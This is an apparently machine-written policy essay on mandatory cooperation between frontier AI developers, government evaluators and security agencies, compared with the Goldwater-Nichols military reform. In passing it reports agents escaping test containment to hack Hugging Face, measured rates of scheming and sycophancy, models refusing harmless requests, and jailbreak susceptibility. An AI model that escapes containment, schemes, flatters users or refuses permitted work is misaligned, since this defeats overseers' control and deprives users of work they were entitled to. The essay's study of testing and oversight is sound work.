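# Requiring AI developers, government evaluators and security agencies to work together

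## The organisations involved and what a duty to cooperate can mean

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet built. The companies that train these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and guard them against theft and misuse. Governments would like to do part of this work themselves, or at least check it, but they cannot do so alone because the companies hold the models. Intelligence services keep secret much of what they know about hostile states and criminals, so the companies cannot do all of the work either. At the end of 2026, cooperation between companies and government in the United States rested mostly on voluntary agreements, and lawmakers were arguing over whether to make it compulsory.

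"Compulsory cooperation" can mean anything from a duty to file a report to a duty to run a test together, and it can bind companies, public agencies or both.

### Four kinds of body

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at this level; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. It also knows how it trained the model, what it plans to train next and, from its logs, what customers do with the models already on sale. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an information deficit for governments, and gives as a symptom the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out general-purpose models. A developer, however, knows little about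 what foreign intelligence services are planning, and it is not independent when it tests its own models.

A *government evaluator* is a public body that tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Commerce Department, and the British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators specialise in test methods, and they can run the same test on models from rival companies and from foreign ones. For example, NIST reports that in April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. However, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

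*Security agencies* know about threats. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity within the defence department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian systems such as hospitals and power grids. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that the government could give developers both intelligence about attackers and lessons from its long experience running secure facilities. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. But the agencies do not own the models, and CSET finds that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and its partner agencies need more AI expertise.

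A *third-party evaluator* is a private or non-profit body that is neither developer nor government, such as METR or Apollo Research, which both test for dangerous capabilities and a tendency to deceive. Such a body has the advantage of answering to neither side, but it needs a developer's permission to test, and developers can limit its access or stop using it, as the Associated Press notes in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CSET adds that outside researchers would need a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions, so that a company could not sue them or close their accounts over a test it disliked. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that such organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take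 the government's place.

Kolt and colleagues say a public body needs four qualities if developers are to entrust it with safety information: it must protect secrets, understand the technology, have the resources and authority to act, and be impartial. It is hard to name an American agency with all four. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, but it has no authority. An intelligence agency protects secrets well, but outsiders can seldom check whether it is impartial. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber findings to a cybersecurity agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency. This is sensible, but the agencies would then need to talk to each other.

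### A test of whether a model helps with cyber attacks

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know, before release, whether it would help someone attack a power company's network.

Security agencies can help decide what a test should ask the model to attempt. The NSA, for example, may know which weaknesses hostile states are currently exploiting and which techniques would be new to them, but it cannot publish the list. Government and third-party evaluators are good at turning that knowledge into a test, with an isolated copy of a network, a set of tasks and a rule for scoring. The publicly sold version of the model may refuse requests for help with attacks, so testing it partly measures the refusals. To measure the underlying skill, evaluators need the developer to supply a version with weaker safeguards and a record of each step the model took. To show why the record matters,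 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way.

If the model completes three tasks out of ten, that score means little on its own. The developer's engineers may suspect that better instructions or more computing time would raise it to six. The evaluator can compare it with the scores of other companies' models. The security agency can judge whether attackers can already do those three things with existing tools, in which case the model adds little, or whether no criminal group has managed one of them before. If the finding is bad, only the developer can change the model, but it probably doesn't know which power companies to warn.

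A developer working alone would test only against the attacks it knows about. An evaluator on its own could test only the public version of the model, and a security agency would have a list of threats but no model to test against them.

### Five degrees of obligation

The law can leave all this to goodwill, or it can press harder. Five degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the developer must do | What it can still refuse |
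|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever it has promised | Everything, by withdrawing |
| Condition of a benefit | Cooperate, if it wants a contract or legal protection | Cooperation, at the price of the benefit |
| Duty to disclose | Hand over stated information | Any look behind that information |
| Duty to give access | Let outsiders examine the model, records or premises themselves | Help beyond opening the door |
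| Duty to work jointly | Contribute staff, plans and findings to common work | Very little, though the duty binds its partners too |

A *mandate* is a legal duty to cooperate that is backed by a sanction, so a *voluntary agreement* is not a mandate even when a president witnesses it. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside audits. When officials and signatories met on 3 December to set dates, the White House announced that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed for his company and welcomed the accord, but he argues that the public is endangered if even one company retreats from its promises, according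 to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals.

When cooperation is a *condition of a benefit*, a company can refuse but loses the benefit if it does. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. If agencies bought only models that had passed such an evaluation, a developer could skip it but would lose the sale. The pressure to cooperate depends on how much the benefit is worth to the company, so one with many private customers may feel little of it.

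Under a *duty to disclose*, the developer has no such choice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But a company that only has to report still chooses many of the tests and writes the account of them, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

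A *duty to give access* lets an outside organisation make its own checks. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release.

Most of the difficulty lies in getting from access to joint work, because both sides can comply with a duty to give access without working together. Access runs in one direction. In the cyber test, the developer opens an account for the NSA, hands over the documents on the list and waits. The NSA's testers may not know how to instruct an unfamiliar model well, and may mistake the poor results for a sign that it is harmless. A duty limited to access gives the developer's engineers no reason to correct them. The NSA may also send back recommendations without explaining them, because the reasons are secret, and the engineers then have to repair a fault that nobody will describe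 to them.

A *duty to work jointly* would require the two sides to agree beforehand on the tasks and on what score would count as alarming, put their staff in the same room and share the results. It would also require the government agency to give security clearances to some of the company's engineers, tell them at least part of what it knows, and finish on time. Gottheimer's bill goes a small way in this direction, since it would let a developer deploy its model if the government missed the deadline for its review, but a deadline does not produce a shared plan. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as a company's own employees goes further, and Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company. But even with that access, the employees may have no obligation to help the evaluators beyond giving them a login.

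There are good arguments against requiring joint work. It is hard to enforce, because a court can establish whether a company opened the account but can hardly establish whether its engineers offered their best ideas. It may also weaken the testers' independence, since testers who plan with a company and share an office with its staff may come to see its model as the company does. Plain access is better for a surprise inspection. The duties to give access and to work jointly can also apply to different stages of the same test, so that the developer and the agency design it together and the agency alone decides what the result means.

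### Three relations

The word "cooperation" also leaves unclear who is cooperating with whom. Most attention goes to cooperation between companies and government, where the obstacle is secrecy on both sides. CSET observes that developers may withhold news of advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and news of incidents to protect their reputation. Agencies withhold intelligence that would expose a source or a method. CSET thinks agencies could still share a good deal, such as their practices for protecting secure facilities, without revealing any source.

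Between companies, the obstacle to cooperation is rivalry. A developer that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards helps its competitors by telling them, and it may worry that talking to them at all would breach competition law. Several developers share some safety and security information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any, and commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models go to the government alone. They admit that safety information is hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. A technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure that others should know about, but it is also part of what makes the product good.

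A law that binds only companies does nothing to make agencies cooperate with each other. Congress could give the NSA every kind of access it wanted and still leave CAISI uninformed. Agencies do have a joint taskforce, TRAINS, which began with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. It had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the taskforce did not help much when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, that year. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders, in which the test results seem to have had little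 effect. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the White House planned to take three senior CAISI officials under its own direction, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### From voluntary commitments to the dispute over mandatory review

In 2023 several leading developers promised the Biden administration to report what their systems could and could not do, and some promised the British government early access to their models. President Biden then required developers of the largest models, by executive order, to report on their training and the results of their safety tests. His administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST that November, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President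 Trump revoked Biden's AI directives in the first week of his second term, and on 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick criticises regulation "under the guise of national security" but keeps the centre working on testing, through voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. In the autumn of 2026, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, and NIST still uses the old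 abbreviation in some headlines.

By then the argument had moved from the centre's name to whether testing should be compulsory. In June 2026 Trump ordered a framework under which developers could show new models to the government before release, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licences or preclearance. The White House finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gottheimer and Amodei want the review to be mandatory, and on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require tests by state agencies or licensed third parties. Trump has answered such demands by saying that strict rules would slow American companies down and let China catch up. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation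 In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for a compulsory framework but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with Trump still in the White House.

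## How companies and governments test AI models together today

Voluntary testing was already under way when the dispute over compulsory review began. American developers let government evaluators test models before release, and some have given them much more access than an ordinary user gets. This record helps in judging whether a mandate is necessary, because it shows how much companies will do when they are free to refuse.

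### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set out how the institute would get access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also work together to study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

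MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated these two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 announcement was about safety research, whereas NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts national security first, adds testing in classified environments, and lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims.

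According to the same announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is a respectable number for a small office, but it is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests after release as well as before, and NIST does not list the models. Outsiders also do not know how many new models the companies finished in the same period, so they cannot work out what share CAISI tested.

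The agreements leave many decisions to the developer. NIST writes that they support "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a bad report decides what to do about it. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they don't. The announcement doesn't give CAISI the power to delay a release. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

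### An evaluation from agreement to publication

Before testing begins, the company and the evaluator have to agree on who may see the model, how the evaluator will protect it and what each side may say afterwards. Either can withdraw at this point. NIST allows evaluators from across government to take part in CAISI's tests. Each extra agency brings expertise but also exposes the company's secrets to more people, and a company worried about this may share less.

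The developer then decides what to hand over. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described what they had given CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with early versions of its safeguards, internal documents on how they worked and live data on what they were detecting. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company switched off selected protections for UK AISI so that testers could examine the others separately. OpenAI also supplied "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual restraints.

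Test results can mislead when testers have too little access or too much. Testers who see only the finished product may fail to break it simply because they lacked time or information, while those who see everything may find faults that no criminal could. OpenAI raises the second problem about its own case, saying that UK AISI had tools and inside knowledge that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI had also suspended the system that normally bans suspicious accounts. A useful report therefore has to state which version the testers had and how much help they received.

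Somebody must also decide where the test will run. A classified environment, which the government controls, lets testers use secret knowledge of threats, but engineers without a security clearance may be unable to watch the test or see its full results. Any environment can also fail to contain the agents being tested. The UK Parliament has published a letter asking the minister for AI about an incident in July 2026, in which several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic has admitted to similar escapes. In response to such risks, CAISI, the NSA and CISA wrote ten voluntary practices for developers, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. One is to confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work. The partners in a joint test would also need to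 agree beforehand on who can stop it, since the developer may see the warning first while the evaluator controls the machines.

Evaluators choose the tests, ideally with advice from people who know the model, and they can misjudge what they find. In 2025 CAISI discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. It at first thought the weaknesses were useless to attackers, but further analysis showed they were useful. A team with a fixed deadline might have stopped at the first conclusion. This matters because the executive order of June 2026 has participating developers provide certain models for up to 30 days.

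Evaluators report their findings to the developer. In the OpenAI work, UK AISI reported a problem, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and UK AISI tested again, with meetings roughly once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical periods. Such contact helps findings reach the right people promptly, but retesting depends on the developer's willingness to supply a new version of the model. Evaluators who don't receive one have only the company's assurance that the fix works.

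The last step is publication, and the public depends on both the companies and the government institutes for it. Readers learned of the September 2025 results mainly from the companies' own posts, and the two institutes then pointed to those posts. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. The article contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. There are good reasons to keep some AI findings secret, particularly unrepaired weaknesses, but they don't explain why an evaluator would publish nothing.

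### What the tests with government evaluators improved

The clearest result comes from ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team had early access, which helped it understand the product's design, and then tested the released version. It found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, and credits the discovery to the team's combination of specialists in conventional cybersecurity and specialists in AI agents. The team seems to have found the weaknesses after release, so testing that ended on launch day would have missed them.

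UK AISI began working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain the programs that screen for dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, anyone trying to defeat the whole system would probably attract attention.

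Anthropic reports similar gains for the screening programs that protect its Claude models. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of these programs, before and after deployment, and found various weaknesses. In one case, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address a whole class of problem instead of repairing only the single fault. The two bodies also advised Anthropic on what evidence to require before trusting its assumptions about threats. In separate work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic deployed a program that looks for attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes, and it said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

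These accounts may be one-sided, because the companies wrote them and companies seldom publish a story in which they ignored a serious fault that a government tester found. NIST does say that CAISI's research and evaluations led to concrete security improvements at both companies, and UK AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had in-depth access, including to tools and details that are not public. But both institutes need the companies' permission for the next test, which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing them. The posts also don't show how much of the improvement came from the government's work. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, which might have found some of the same faults.

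Even allowing for that, OpenAI went well beyond giving UK AISI access. It built special configurations in response to UK AISI's results to improve the next round of testing, which is close to what a duty to work together would try to require.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Rival companies have also tried joint testing without a government evaluator. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in parallel on 27 August. They tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend, and focused on what harmful things it might try to do if given the chance. All the models had already been released. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models for the other's testers.

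*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Most of the work went into simulated conversations. An AI agent based on Claude started from 250 prompts, played the user and invented difficult situations. The team then reviewed what the tested model had done. The scores for cooperation with misuse, for example, came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 assigned the scores, and in nearly all cases it was not told which model it was judging.

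No model from either company turned out to be severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

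OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models on different questions. They followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to talk them out of it, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims.

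Both companies rightly avoid treating these results as a ranking of their models. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human testers had originally devised to make OpenAI's models fail, so Claude's good performance was not very surprising. OpenAI also found that errors by its automatic grader had made Claude look weaker than it was in one jailbreak test. Anthropic used its own model both to conduct the test conversations and to grade them. It had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with that model, and it could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

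OpenAI and Anthropic were both willing and had skilled staff, but each had only partial access to the other's systems. They exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, which is fair to the company under test but also lets it argue for gentler wording. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5. The exercise did show that a competitor will try things that a developer's own team has not thought of. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios useful for that reason, and suggested that bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could help by standardising the tools, so that the next exercise would take less work.

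### Is voluntary access enough?

The case for keeping this testing voluntary is stronger than critics usually admit. Five large developers signed agreements with CAISI although no law required them to. They supplied unreleased models, and at least two of them fixed problems the testers found. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that testers find more through long collaboration than in a single test, and such collaboration requires trust. A company that expected a penalty for every fault might send lawyers instead of engineers to the weekly meeting with testers.

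A mandate would also do little about some of the present limits. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the successor left after a few months. With this budget and turnover, CAISI would struggle to test every frontier model even if each developer delivered one on time, and a mandate might lengthen the queue of models waiting to be tested. A duty on companies would not make CAISI publish unless the law also bound CAISI.

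Participation is uneven, however. Neither of the two CAISI announcements names Meta, which signed the White House accord in September 2026. The depth of testing also varies, and a developer that provides only the public version of a model can still tell its customers that the government tested it. The accord may not do much to change this. According to CNA, its signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has brought in four outside organisations to study its systems from within, though they still need the company's permission to do so.

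The most serious weakness is that developers are free to withdraw, as events in Britain showed in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving UK AISI access beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before release. The company gave no public reason. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so its access now depended on the developer.

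Three weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The administration said it wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the British government said it was still working closely with the United States and both developers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

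A year earlier, UK AISI had been an exemplary partner, with access to unfinished safeguards and weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers. Its access depended on the companies' permission, which a foreign government could ask them to withdraw, and nothing in the quality of its work explains the change. An American mandate would not have helped, because it would have guaranteed access only for American agencies. Britain would need its own law or an agreement with Washington, and even a British law would be hard to apply to a model that a company had not yet offered in Britain.

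CAISI's own government is unlikely to object to its tests, but a developer that is in a hurry or in a quarrel with the administration might stop cooperating. OpenAI wants federal legislation to create a national framework in which the federal government leads the tests of the most advanced systems and a stronger CAISI carries them out. Voluntary access has worked well for finding faults in the models of companies that want to know about them. But it cannot assure the public that every frontier model has been through the same tests, and a developer has the most reason to withdraw when it expects its model to fail.

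## How the US military services were made to work together

Until 1986 the American armed services worked together voluntarily, much as AI developers and CAISI do now. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps all answered to the secretary of defense, but each could block a plan it disliked and run its own part of an operation from Washington. Congress took away much of that freedom with the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Officers call the Act's aim *jointness*, meaning that separate services plan, train and operate as one force. The services fought the Act for years but now run operations the way it prescribes.

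### Forty years of consent

James Locher, who led the Senate staff work on the Act, traces the trouble to the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the heads of the services, in February 1942, and its members decided to give advice only when they all agreed. *Has It Worked?* (Locher, 2001) describes a meeting about a British suggestion to move steel from battleships to convoy escorts and landing craft. When Admiral William Leahy remarked that the vote looked like three to one, Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, replied that the Joint Chiefs did not vote on matters in which the Navy had an interest.

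After World War II, President Truman wanted a single department with one chief of staff. The Navy found the idea alien because it had a long tradition of independent command at sea. It also feared losing its aircraft, and the Marine Corps feared for its existence. Congress largely took their side, partly because its members had more say over where ships were built and troops were stationed when several services shared authority. The law it passed in 1947 left the services loosely joined.

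President Eisenhower obtained a stronger law in 1958. It removed the service chiefs from the chain of command and gave full operational command to the *combatant commanders*, the officers in charge of all American forces in a region such as Europe or the Pacific. According to Locher, the military departments never complied with the part that strengthened the commanders and kept an informal role in operations. Some of what Congress ordered in 1986 had already been law for 28 years.

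### Tehran, Grenada and Beirut

In April 1980 the US military tried to rescue 53 Americans held hostage in Tehran. Only six of the eight helicopters reached Desert One, the meeting point in the Iranian desert, and one of those broke down, which left too few to continue. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died.

Mechanical trouble ended the mission, but poor preparation had made it fragile. The planners had six months, yet the units trained separately and first met at Desert One. Colonel James Kyle, the senior commander there, recalled that four commanders had incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later told senators that every service had wanted a part in the raid and that this had not made it more cohesive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols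 at 30*.

The United States invaded Grenada in October 1983, after a Marxist coup, to rescue American students. The invasion succeeded despite poor coordination among the services. Army units on the island could not reach Navy ships by radio. Some officers flew out to the USS Guam to arrange air support and borrowed a Navy radio, but could not use it because they lacked the Navy's clearance codes. One officer reportedly used a calling card at a pay phone to ask his headquarters in North Carolina for help. The troops found their way with tourist maps. Navy aircraft mistakenly hit a mental hospital and then an Army brigade headquarters, wounding 17 soldiers. A Senate study raised the question of why the services could not simply buy compatible equipment.

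In the same month, a bomb killed 241 servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. The Marines there officially belonged to US European Command, but its deputy commander, General Smith, said they really worked for the Navy's headquarters in Europe and his command could only advise them on protection against terrorism. Investigators found 31 units in Beirut that reported directly to the Pentagon. The Navy also planned its ships' movements off Lebanon before telling the officers who were supposed to be in command.

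### General Jones goes to Congress

By then General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already told Congress that it would have to impose reform. On 3 February 1982, about five months before he retired, he told a closed session of the House Armed Services Committee that the system was broken and that he had failed to reform it from inside. He made the case publicly that spring in an article, "Why the Joint Chiefs of Staff Must Change". He complained, among other things, that the Joint Chiefs' advice was neither timely nor useful, because they weakened it until no service objected. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, testified that their advice usually went unread.

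The heads of the Army and the Air Force at first supported Jones, while those of the Navy and the Marine Corps opposed him. But the supporters retired, and by the summer of 1983 all five members of the Joint Chiefs were against reform. So were Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and President Reagan. The House of Representatives held extensive hearings and passed a bill in August 1982, but John Tower of Texas, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, kept it on the Pentagon's side.

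The balance shifted toward reform in 1985. Goldwater, a Republican, took over the Senate committee, and he and Sam Nunn, its senior Democrat, made reform their priority. A presidential commission under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, endorsed much of what the two committees were considering. Admiral William Crowe became Chairman of the Joint Chiefs in October 1985 and privately supported reform, although the Pentagon still officially opposed it.

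The Navy and the Marine Corps argued to the end that the law would damage the services' ability to fight. The legislation passed committee by a single vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate then passed it 95 to 0 in May 1986, according to a legislative summary from the DoD Office of Inspector General, so the resistance must have collapsed quickly once the bill reached the floor. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Signing the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*, thanked Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs for their "patience and perseverance", although they had resisted the reform. The struggle had lasted four years and 241 days by Locher's count, longer than America's part in the Second World War.

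### What each change took away, and from whom

The first change, under the U.S. Congress' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act* (1986), made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the sole principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense. He consults the service chiefs as he thinks appropriate but no longer needs their agreement, so no chief can veto his advice. If a chief submits a different opinion, the Chairman must present it together with his own, under procedures that prevent undue delay. A chief may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.

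Congress then put the Joint Staff under the Chairman. The staff had previously answered to all the chiefs, and any service could in effect stop a paper at any of five levels of review. The services lost that control over the drafts in 1986. Since then, the Chairman has chosen the staff's officers from lists that the services must fill with their most outstanding people. To avoid creating a new centre of military power, Congress also capped the Joint Staff at 1,627 people from October 1988 and prohibited it from operating as a general staff for all the armed forces.

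The chain of command now ran from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders. Service chiefs who had been sending orders to their own ships or troops abroad could no longer do so. The Chairman outranks every other officer but may not command any forces, although the president can send messages to the commanders through him. The services had to assign their combat forces to the combatant commands, and only the secretary can authorise a transfer from one command to another.

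Congress also listed a combatant commander's powers in detail, which probably explains why the 1986 law succeeded where the 1958 law had failed. A commander can organise the forces, decide how to use them, and direct joint training and supply. His consent is normally needed to appoint his immediate subordinates and staff, and he can suspend them and convene courts-martial. These powers reduced the authority of the officers who led each service's contingent within a command. Crowe, who had been a regional commander, recalled that these officers stood between him and the forces in the field and that the service chiefs could use them to get around him. The Act also requires a commander to tell the secretary promptly if he considers his authority insufficient.

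The service chiefs kept the large job of organising, training and equipping forces, and with it most of the people and money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* describes the services as the real centres of power before the Act and says their roles have shrunk starkly since. Locher gives a milder description, in which the drafters wanted a balance and regarded the services as the foundation on which everything else had to rest.

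One sentence of the Act requires the service secretaries, and the soldiers and civilians under them, to "cooperate fully" with the staff of the secretary of defense. Instead of relying on this general duty, Congress made changes that are easier to check than full cooperation. It changed who could refuse, who gave orders and who chose the staff, and it made service outside an officer's own branch a condition of promotion to general or admiral.

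### Did the reform work?

American forces invaded Panama in December 1989 and drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, and both operations went much better than Desert One. Chiarelli, writing a few years after the Gulf War, reports that both critics and supporters credited the Act with better joint operations, and cites the two campaigns as evidence. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded in the Gulf, said the Act had given his subordinate commanders clear lines of authority. General Colin Powell, the Chairman during the war, told Congress that people no longer accused the services of fighting each other.

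Victory in the Gulf War is weak evidence by itself that the new chain of command worked better, because the US also won in Grenada under the old one. The Gulf War is particularly hard to interpret. American defence budgets had risen steeply in the early 1980s, and the forces of 1991 had stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and far more precision-guided weapons than those of 1980. Iraq had weaker equipment, could not contest the air for long, and gave the coalition more than five months to assemble its troops. With these advantages, the coalition might have won quickly under the old chain of command too. Preparation time can't be the whole explanation, since the planners of the Iran rescue had six months.

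Operation Provide Comfort, the 1991 relief mission for Kurds in northern Iraq, is better evidence because it shows a change in command that money and better weapons would not have brought about. The operation came under European Command, which had been unable to direct the Marines in Beirut eight years earlier. Admiral Leighton Smith, who then worked on operations at the Joint Staff, wrote that the officers in charge knew exactly whom they reported to. Officials in Washington did not call the commander in Turkey with orders, and the same was true of five other joint task forces set up during Smith's 21 months in the job.

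Locher graded the results in 2001, after 15 years of experience.

| Aim of the Act | Locher's grade | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better military advice | A | The Chairman no longer has to clear his advice with each service |
| Clear responsibility for commanders | A | The chain of command is short and everyone knows it |
| Enough authority for commanders | A | Their powers match those the military traditionally gives a unit commander |
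| Effective operations | A | Repeated successes, though common doctrine came slowly |
| Stronger civilian authority | B-minus | The secretary's own office performed worse than the Joint Staff |
| Officers qualified for joint work | C-plus | Officers sought the experience themselves, while the department had no plan for them |
| Strategy and contingency planning | C | Plans improved, but published strategies clung to the past |
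| Efficient use of resources | D | The services went on buying Cold War systems |
| Management and administration | D | Large staffs and duplicate headquarters remained |

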